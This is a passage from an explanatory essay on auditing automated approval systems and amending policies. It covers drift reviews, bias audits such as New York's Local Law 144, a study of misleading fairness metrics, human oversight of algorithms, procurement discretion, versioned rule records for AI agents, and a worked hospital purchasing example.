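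The solver can also find faults within the policy. If one clause exempts orders under £10,000 from review and another requires review of orders over £10,000, it will show that neither covers an order for exactly £10,000. If two clauses contradict each other, it can produce a case in which a clerk could not obey both.

Somebody first has to turn the policy into logic, and that person can misread it the same way the programmer did. The solver would then report that two wrong versions agree. A solver also needs each rule to have a single meaning, and the rules in the road transport regulation in *When logic lays down the law* did not always have one. Nor can the solver check facts that the rules leave out. If no condition mentions how workers were recruited, it can't find the factory with the confiscated passports.

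### Does the system still do its original job?

All the comparisons so far can be right when made and wrong a year later. In a 2026 post for the Oxford Business Blog (summarised by the trade publication PYMNTS), Erpenbach argues that approval procedures often miss changes in how an organisation uses a system. She proposes "functional continuity reviews", in which a company's board periodically asks whether a system still has the same function, carries the same risks and influences the same decisions as when it was approved.

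Erpenbach gives three ordinary examples. Staff start to follow a tool's recommendations routinely, so that the recommendation becomes the decision. A department buys a system to summarise documents and later uses it to rank them. A supplier updates the model behind a product, which changes the product's behaviour, but nobody starts a new assessment. In each case, the approval documents may accurately describe what the organisation used to do but not what it does now. Erpenbach suggests treating major model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other systems as possible triggers for a review.

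To carry out such a review, an organisation needs a record of what the system was doing at the start. For the hospital group's purchasing check, it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | At approval | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uniform spending that falls under the £10,000 limit | 12% | 94% |
| Listed vendors that send sewing to another workshop | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
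| Orders that a clerk stopped after the software approved them | 21 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first two rows show drift clearly enough to justify reviewing the limit and the certificate rule. The third could mean that the software has improved or that the clerks have stopped reading. Planting a few orders that any attentive clerk would stop could help show which it is.

This seems a sensible remedy for drift. A yearly count of Starling's foreign payments, for example, would have given the bank an obvious reason to review its screening. But the proposal is supported by argument and examples, not by a trial, and a board could easily treat the review as routine paperwork. The review would also not detect a check that was wrong from the start and has not changed since.

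### Ethics-based audits and independent verification

An ethics-based audit starts from principles, such as fairness or respect for privacy, and checks whether a system and the people who run it follow them. The auditors may read design documents, interview staff, test the system and talk to people affected by its decisions. Because they start from the principles, they can question the policy's criteria, which auditors checking only for compliance would take as given. At the hospital group, an ethics-based auditor might ask why anybody treats the certificate as evidence about recruiters.

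An auditor cannot measure fairness directly, so she has to choose something observable, such as the refusal rates of different groups, and that choice can create a new proxy gap. An organisation that commissions its own audit also has some influence over the scope. It may let the auditors examine how the software applies the certificate rule but not whether the rule should exist.

Independence would reduce this last problem, and limited evidence suggests that a lack of it has contributed to major failures. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how well language models predict the effects of policies, but an appendix covers 11 governance failures, from the Fukushima nuclear accident to the Boeing 737 MAX, that official inquiries or similar investigations had examined. Each failure has one label for the safeguard that failed, such as enforcement, timeliness or verification,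 based on the official report.

Three of the 11 failures involved automated systems that wrongly accused people: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software. Le and colleagues label all three as failures of verification, meaning that officials trusted the systems' output without an independent audit or appeal. A language model given only a neutral summary of the facts assigned the same label to all three, and its labels matched the official reports for 8 of the 11 failures.

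Three famous scandals cannot show how common this fault is. The model may also have recognised them from its training, even when given a neutral summary. Reducing a long inquiry to one word loses a lot of detail, and the researchers' earlier labels agreed with the official reports on only four of the eight cases they had coded. The researchers also did not test whether an audit would have prevented anything.

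Tribunals and the Ombudsman both examined Robodebt, so it is too simple to say the scheme had no independent audit or appeal. But the tribunals could correct only one debt at a time, and the Ombudsman reached the wrong answer on the most important point.

Independent studies of real decisions seem uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that there is plenty of research on public employment and welfare systems but comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use. In Germany, for instance, researchers used administrative records to study models that the employment service had not deployed. The paper audits five years of real decisions from a working public employment system, comparing demographic groups at each stage of recruitment and over time. Following cases through every stage matters because an early filter that looks harmless can determine who reaches a later, fair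 one.

### A hiring audit with one measure

An audit is also a check, so it can test too little in the same ways as the system it examines. The American cybersecurity scheme, for example, authorised assessors without confirming that they met all its requirements.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year and to publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them.

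The audit can reveal a large difference that an employer had not noticed. But a tool that ignored the applications and selected 30 per cent of people by lottery would have impact ratios all close to 1, the best possible result, although it would be useless for finding people who can do the job. Another tool might reject nearly every applicant with a gap in their employment history, which could shut out many people who have been ill. The audit would not show this either, because the law does not require auditors to compare disabled applicants with others.

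The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and meet the audit requirement, though other laws against discrimination still apply. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a person's decision. An employer that believes its managers decide for themselves can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or has broken the law.

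### Better numbers and worse help

A measure can also improve while the people it is meant to protect become worse off. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They built an early-warning model of the kind colleges buy to predict which students will struggle. Advisers proactively contact only the students the model flags.

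Colleges usually buy these systems from vendors and cannot change the model. To match this restriction, McConvey and colleagues adjusted only the model's predictions, trying six published methods for making them fairer. As well as the fairness scores, they checked which students each method added to or removed from the advisers' lists.

One method aimed to give successful men and women an equal chance that the model would correctly predict their success. It almost did so.

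| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful women whom the model predicts will succeed | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Successful men whom the model predicts will succeed | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Difference | 3.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Struggling women whom the model wrongly predicts will succeed | 56.1% | 83.7% |
| Struggling men whom the model wrongly predicts will succeed | 40.6% | 73.4% |

The method closed the gap by predicting success for nearly everybody. The model had flagged about 44 of every 100 struggling women for help, and with the method it flagged 16. For struggling men, the number fell from 59 to 27. In an approval system, the same change would mean many more wrong approvals.

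A second fairness measure might not have exposed this. The difference between men and women in the last two rows also shrank, from 15.5 to 10.3 percentage points, although both groups were much worse off. Any measure of the difference between groups can improve when everyone's treatment gets worse. Counting the struggling students who received no flag would have revealed the harm. Overall accuracy also fell, from about 84 to 79 per cent.

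Two other methods for correcting unfairness favoured the wrong group because of a proxy gap. The researchers' versions assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. At this college the smaller group was international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often than domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students whom the model missed from 56.3 to 77.3 per cent.

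Another method predicted success for about half of each group, which gave nearly equal rates but would have flagged about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term and could not use the list to decide whom to see first.

McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the measures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that affect people persist or get worse. The term doesn't imply an intent to deceive. An auditor who looked only at the first three rows of that table would have approved the change. The study covers one college and simulated restrictions, and the researchers had to adapt some of the methods to this setting, so other versions of those methods might do better. It also tests ways of correcting a system, not ways of auditing one.

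An organisation can test an audit before relying on it by applying the auditors' method to a system with a known fault, such as the hiring lottery or a purchasing check that ignores expiry dates, and seeing whether the method detects the fault. An audit that passes the lottery may still be a reasonable test for one kind of discrimination, but the organisation then knows that it needs another way to find out whether a hiring tool selects people who can do the job.

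## How should the policy or the check be amended?

An audit can show that the software conflicts with the policy, or the policy with the stated value, but the organisation still has to decide which to change. It will usually want to correct the software in the first case and the policy in the second. Sometimes, though, the practice is better than the rule. For example, few drivers would want to remove a red-light camera's grace period, even though it departs from the letter of the law.

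Amending a policy to match the check can remove the contradiction between them without helping anyone. The FCA asked Starling to update its policy to match its practice, but that change alone would have left the sanctions screen as narrow as before. Similarly, the hospital group could replace its promise about forced labour with a promise to buy certified uniforms.

### Judging policies and judging cases

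If the people responsible for a policy think one of its results is wrong, that doesn't by itself show that the policy should change, because people apply different standards to cases and to policies, even when the choice is otherwise the same. In *Fairness and Merit in the Selection of Advantaged and Disadvantaged Applicants*, Munguia Gomez (2023) reports experiments on this difference that he ran with his adviser, Emma Levine.

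In one experiment, admissions officers and college counsellors at a national conference imagined running a university's admissions. They chose between two applicants who differed only in that one had a higher family income and a higher score on the SAT, an American college entrance test. They also chose between two admissions policies, and the typical applicant under each policy was described with the same income and score as one of the two individuals. Some participants chose between the applicants first, and others chose between the policies first. Forty per cent contradicted their first choice when they made the second moments later.

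In another experiment, people recruited for their experience in technology chose between a man who had scored 8.1 on a coding test and a woman who had scored 8.0, or between policies that would favour one or the other. A different version applied the policy only to one last pair of applicants, so choosing a policy had the same effect as choosing a person.

| Participants | Chose the higher-scoring person | Chose the policy favouring that person |
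|---|---|---|
| 180 admissions staff, first choices only | 70% | 37% |
| 360 people recruited for technology experience | 64% | 53% |
| 802 online participants, policy for one pair only | 57% | 46% |
| 716 graduates, told to keep two kinds of fairness in mind | 55% | 29% |
| 630 graduates, told to put overall fairness first | 41% | 27% |

People were more likely to favour the lower-scoring, disadvantaged applicant when they chose a policy than when they chose a person. Overall, the odds were about two and a half times as high, and the difference appeared in 15 of 16 preregistered studies.

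Munguia Gomez's explanation is that people who choose between individuals think more about what each one has earned, which he calls microjustice, while people who choose a policy give more weight to how places are distributed overall, which he calls macrojustice. The last two rows of the table come from an experiment that tested this. All participants read about both kinds of fairness, and some also read that their university gave priority to the overall distribution. Reading this hardly affected which policy people chose, but it brought their choices between individuals closer to the policy choices, and the gap shrank from 26 to 14 percentage points. It did not significantly change which choice people called fair, so they seem to have followed the university's priority without coming to share it.

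The experiments used imaginary decisions based on a few facts, and real admissions officers have much more information. They also can't show which answer is right. A college that has promised to widen access would see the choices between individuals as the mistake, while one that has promised to admit the highest scorers would see the policy as the mistake. Chicago Booth Review's *Explaining the Gap between Diversity Policies and Recruiting Decisions* (2022) reports Munguia Gomez's advice that organisations should guide decision-makers towards the standard that fits the organisation's goals, which requires settling those goals first.

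Anyone amending a policy risks reaching a conclusion that depends on how the evidence is presented. A reviewer who reads one refused application at a time may well find the policy unfair, while a board that sees only yearly totals may find nothing wrong with it. Whoever decides should look at both individual cases and totals. The 802-person study provides tentative evidence that this would help, because the gap was no longer statistically clear among participants who considered both kinds of fairness before they chose.

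It can also help to work out what the current rule favours. *Auditing What Policies Value* describes a method that compares how a policy ranks people with how much each person would benefit. The researchers tried it on PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked indigenous households higher than others. They estimated that indigenous households also benefited much more, so a ranking designed only to maximise total benefit would have placed them higher too. The programme's ranking therefore implied no extra concern for their welfare. An official who wanted to give indigenous households special priority would have to change the rule, even though it already ranked them higher.

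### Repairing the check or adding to it

If the policy is right but the software checks too little, the organisation can fix the software. At the hospital group, this means making it read each certificate's expiry date. This change is easy to code, but somebody must then enter a date for every certificate, and a typing mistake can stop a good vendor's orders or let an expired certificate through. Staff under pressure may also start entering whatever date the software will accept.

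Repairs take more work when a rule depends on earlier events. Kaptein and colleagues point out that software can test some rules, such as one requiring an AI agent's file to name an owner and a purpose, just once, before the agent starts work. It must test a rule about the agent's earlier actions at every relevant step.

Organisations also tend to fix only the faults that people complain about. Even if each fix is reasonable, the fixes can bias a check, as the one-sided corrections to the Veterans Affairs prompt did.

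If the policy's requirements are too weak, the simplest amendment is to add a criterion. In the thousand-application example, 18 of the 20 bad applications passed once the applicants had learned the check. Suppose the organisation adds a second, unrelated criterion that passes 95 per cent of good applications and 40 per cent of bad ones, the same rates as the original check when it was new. Later the bad applicants learn this criterion too, and 90 per cent of them meet it.

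| | One criterion, learned | Second criterion added | Both criteria learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good applications refused | 49 of 980 | 96 of 980 | 96 of 980 |
| Bad applications approved | 18 of 20 | about 7 of 20 | about 16 of 20 |
| Wrong approvals as a share of all approvals | 1.9% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The improvement is nearly gone by the end, but the organisation still refuses about twice as many good applicants. Even the temporary improvement depends on the two criteria being unrelated. If the same consultant prepares a factory's certificate and its labour policy, a factory that can obtain one can probably obtain the other. Managers do seem less likely to mistake a measure for the goal when they have several measures of it. But organisations rarely remove a criterion, since nobody wants to be blamed for dropping one that would have prevented the next scandal.

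### Replacing the proxy

When meeting a criterion is no longer good evidence that the value is being upheld, it may be better to replace the criterion with a more direct check. For forced labour, this might be confidential interviews in which workers say whether they paid a recruiter and who holds their passports. A factory that uses forced labour can obtain a certificate more easily than it can get forty workers to tell the same false story.

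Interviewing workers is expensive, because somebody has to visit each factory with an interpreter and find a place where the workers can talk freely. Small vendors may be unable to afford this if the buyer makes them pay. The buyer also can't compare this year's interview results with last year's certificates. It could use both for a while and investigate the factories where the results conflict, which would show how much the interviews add.

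However, such a trial will make the new proxy look better than it is, because no orders depend on the interviews yet and nobody has a reason to coach the workers. Once orders do depend on them, a recruiter may hand back workers' passports for the day of the interview. Unannounced visits and varied questions make this harder, but they also make the rule less predictable for honest vendors. The new proxy therefore needs checking again after vendors have had time to adapt.

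### Sending doubtful cases to a person

With escalation, the organisation doesn't have to write a better rule for difficult cases. The software decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a person, who can ask questions and consider facts that the software has no field for.

Governments rely heavily on people to oversee algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm. Seven go further and require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

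Green argues that people are mostly bad at overseeing algorithms. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click a button. People with real authority often defer to the system, so they miss problems it has not flagged and follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces this tendency, known as automation bias, but does not remove it. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People who overrule an algorithm often make the decision worse. American judges regularly detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommended releasing, and they are often harsher to black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

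Explaining the algorithm's output does not seem to help either. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green thinks catching an algorithm's mistakes is close to impossible for agency staff, because the agency adopts the algorithm believing it predicts better than they do.

He also thinks oversight puts the blame on the wrong people. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the chief of police blamed the investigators. But the department's leaders chose to use the system, which the chief has admitted is wrong 96 per cent of the time.

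Green instead proposes examining the decision to adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision it would be used for. It would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, from experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. The agency could go ahead only if the public or an elected body approved its report. Some uses would be banned. For the others, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

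| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

This would make it harder for managers to use human oversight as an excuse for a poor system, but there are several objections to the argument. Much of the evidence concerns people second-guessing a prediction, often with little information of their own. A clerk who receives an order because the software couldn't read the certificate has a different task, and she can telephone the vendor. Green himself cites a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose errors staff often overrode. He also reports that people work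 better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

Institutional review can fail too. Australia's Cabinet committee approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention income averaging, and an elected council could just as easily approve a report that omitted the important part. Full review would also be excessive for software that pays for dinners, though Green proposes it only for high-stakes decisions.

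Escalation therefore seems useful when the person can find out something the software could not, and much less useful when she is only asked to confirm its answer. She also needs enough time and a reason to pay attention. Suppose the hospital group's software escalates 200 orders a year and 6 of them are bad. At 20 minutes each, the clerk needs about 67 hours to review them properly. If she approved every order without looking, she would still be right 97 per cent of the time, and her manager might notice only how quickly she worked. The group could ask her to record her own view before she sees why the software stopped the order, and occasionally plant a bad order among the rest.

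### Giving buyers more discretion

An organisation can go further and let staff decide without a detailed rule. For example, a procurement official could reject a cheap bid for roadwork because they expect the work to be bad. This is sensible if the official is honest and knows about roads, but a corrupt official could use the same power to reject a good bidder who did not pay a bribe.

In *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022) compared public procurement in 187 countries. They asked more than 1,200 lawyers, builders and officials what would happen in their country if a government agency bought $2.5 million worth of road resurfacing. They then scored how far the law and actual practice each limited the agency's discretion, and how good the results were. The results included corruption, favouritism, delays, overspending and poor quality.

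Countries with stricter laws tended to have stricter practice, and countries with stricter practice tended to get better results. But stricter laws did not go with better results overall, because they went with better results where the public sector was less capable and worse results where it was more capable. In countries with more capable public sectors, practice also tended to be stricter than the law required, so officials were limiting their own discretion without being ordered to.

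Bosio and colleagues explain this with a model of an agency that chooses between two bidders, an insider who may offer a bribe and an outsider who will not. Under regulation, the agency must accept the lower bid, while under discretion it may exclude a bidder for poor quality, which nobody outside the agency can verify.

Suppose the insider bids $2.2 million for a road that will soon crack, and the outsider bids $2.4 million for a good one. Under regulation, the government buys the bad road, while an honest official with discretion excludes the insider and buys the good one. If the prices are swapped, the government buys the good road under regulation, but a corrupt official with discretion can exclude the outsider by claiming his work is poor. In the model, officials in more capable countries care more about the public and find bribery more costly, so they mostly use discretion for its proper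 purpose.

The study compares countries at a single point in time, so something else may explain both the laws and the results. The answers also come from typically three to six experts per country, although they agree fairly well with outside measures such as how fast people can drive across each country's largest cities at night. The finding may not hold within a single organisation, but it seems reasonable to ask how well trained and how closely supervised the buyers are before giving them more freedom.

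Evidence from Italy comes closer to showing cause and effect. There, public works above a certain value had to go to an open auction, while below it the buyer could more easily choose whom to invite. *The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared works on either side of that limit. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the observed results were no worse and may have been better. This held after the study accounted for corruption in the buyer's region.

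Corruption could produce repeat winners, but so could buyers rehiring good builders. On average, the outcome data favour the second explanation. However, an average can hide a minority of corrupt buyers, and in the Czech data, firms with hidden owners won more contracts, at higher prices, once officials could choose whom to invite.

The Italian comparison also assumes that buyers did not choose which side of the limit their contracts fell on. *Procurement with Manipulation*, a later working paper by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found substantial manipulation of contract values just below such limits by administrations with appointed leaders, but not by those with elected ones. If this also happened in the earlier data, some of the apparent effect of discretion may be due to the kind of buyer who sought discretion.

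Even honest buyers can make decisions that conflict with what the organisation wants. Munguia Gomez's admissions officers had no reason to cheat, yet their individual choices departed from the policies they preferred. An organisation that gives staff discretion should therefore tell them what overall result it wants and add up their decisions from time to time.

### Owners, versions and expiry dates

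Most of these amendments will become outdated. An organisation can prepare by naming a person responsible for each rule and setting a date when the rule lapses unless that person renews it.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard format for such a record, designed for AI agents. A Policy Card is a structured file that both people and software can read. It sets out what an agent may do, what it must not do, when it has to ask a person and what evidence it must record. Each card has a version number and an owner, and can have start and end dates. A program can compare two versions and list every change, so an auditor doesn't have to read both in full. The organisation can also replay logged decisions against the card to see whether the agent obeyed it.

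Each exception also has a time limit, which is recorded along with the reason for it and who approved it. In an example for a medical triage assistant, a remote clinic can depart from the normal rules for 12 hours if two people approve. This should stop a temporary exception from becoming permanent unnoticed, though a busy clinic could keep it in place by renewing it every 12 hours.

The format cannot ensure that the rules are good or even complete. In Mavračić's banking example, an agent may make a payment of up to 2,000 to someone the customer has paid before, if the other risk checks are clear. It must escalate any payment of 1,000 or more to a new recipient and any payment with certain warning signs, and it must refuse payments with certain other warning signs. But none of the three rules he prints covers a payment of 2,500 to a familiar recipient with no warning signs, or one of 500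 to a new recipient. The full card may cover these cases elsewhere. If it doesn't, the format's validator might not detect the gap, because the tests Mavračić lists check for problems such as missing fields and impossible dates, not for cases that no rule covers.

Mavračić provides worked examples from banking, medical triage and military planning but reports no live deployment, so there is no evidence yet that Policy Cards reduce wrong approvals. Version numbers and expiry dates are familiar tools that could help, for instance by showing reviewers which rule was in force when the software approved an order.

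Expiry dates also take time to manage and can cause failures. An organisation with 200 rules and yearly expiry has to review about four a week, and a tired owner may renew them all without reading them. The organisation must also decide what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. If the old rule continues, the expiry date has little effect, and if approvals stop, a missed deadline could leave a hospital without supplies. Sending cases to a person until someone renews the rule is a reasonable compromise, because work continues but the extra effort gives people a reason to review the rule.

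### One amendment from start to finish

In the invented hospital group, a reviewer investigates ten randomly chosen uniform orders and finds that one came from the factory where a recruiter holds the workers' passports. That order met every condition in the written policy, so the fault is in the policy, not the software.

The group's board decides what to change, because the promise about forced labour was public and the purchasing department should not be able to weaken it. The board keeps the promise. It considers giving buyers more discretion, but a buyer at a desk has no more information about the factory than the software does. It considers dropping the certificate, but keeps it because the auditors do inspect the building and the wage records. It adds interviews with workers.

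| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without review | Under £10,000, listed vendor, valid certificate for the factory | The same, plus interviews at every sewing site in the past year that found no debts and no confiscated passports |
| Missing interview results | Not covered | A buyer decides |
| Exceptions | Not covered | Urgent orders only, with a named approver and a written reason, for up to 14 days |
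| Owner | Nobody named | Head of purchasing |
| Expiry | None | After 12 months, when orders go to a buyer unless the owner has renewed the rule |

Seven of the 30 vendors also use an outside workshop, so there are 37 sites to visit. At £2,000 each, the visits cost £74,000 a year, which the board has to weigh against the hospital's other uses for the money.

Before the new rule takes effect, the group tests it on last year's 400 uniform orders. Nobody interviewed the workers last year, so without interview results the rule would send all 400 to a buyer. The group therefore completes the first round of interviews and applies the results to last year's orders from the same sites, accepting that conditions may have changed. The new rule approves 336 orders, stops 46 and sends 18 to a buyer because two sites refused access.

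Staff then read the 64 orders whose result has changed. Nine of the 46 stopped orders came from a workshop where the only debts were ordinary loans from relatives. The board had written "no debts" when it meant no debts to a recruiter or employer, so it corrects the wording and runs the orders again. The corrected rule stops 37. The group also tries the rule on vendors it had refused and finds that the rule still excludes the sewing cooperative that can't afford a certificate. It decides to pay the cooperative's audit fee.

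The other 37 orders came from sites where workers really were in debt to a recruiter. The group can't undo those purchases, and if it stopped buying at once, the workers might lose their wages and still owe the money. It gives the vendors three months to return the passports and repay the recruitment fees, and tells them it will stop buying if they don't.

The head of purchasing schedules the review for one month before the rule expires. She will look at how many orders went through as urgent exceptions and whether more vendors have started using outside workshops. She also budgets for unannounced interviews at five randomly chosen sites, because by then every vendor will know what the interviewers ask.
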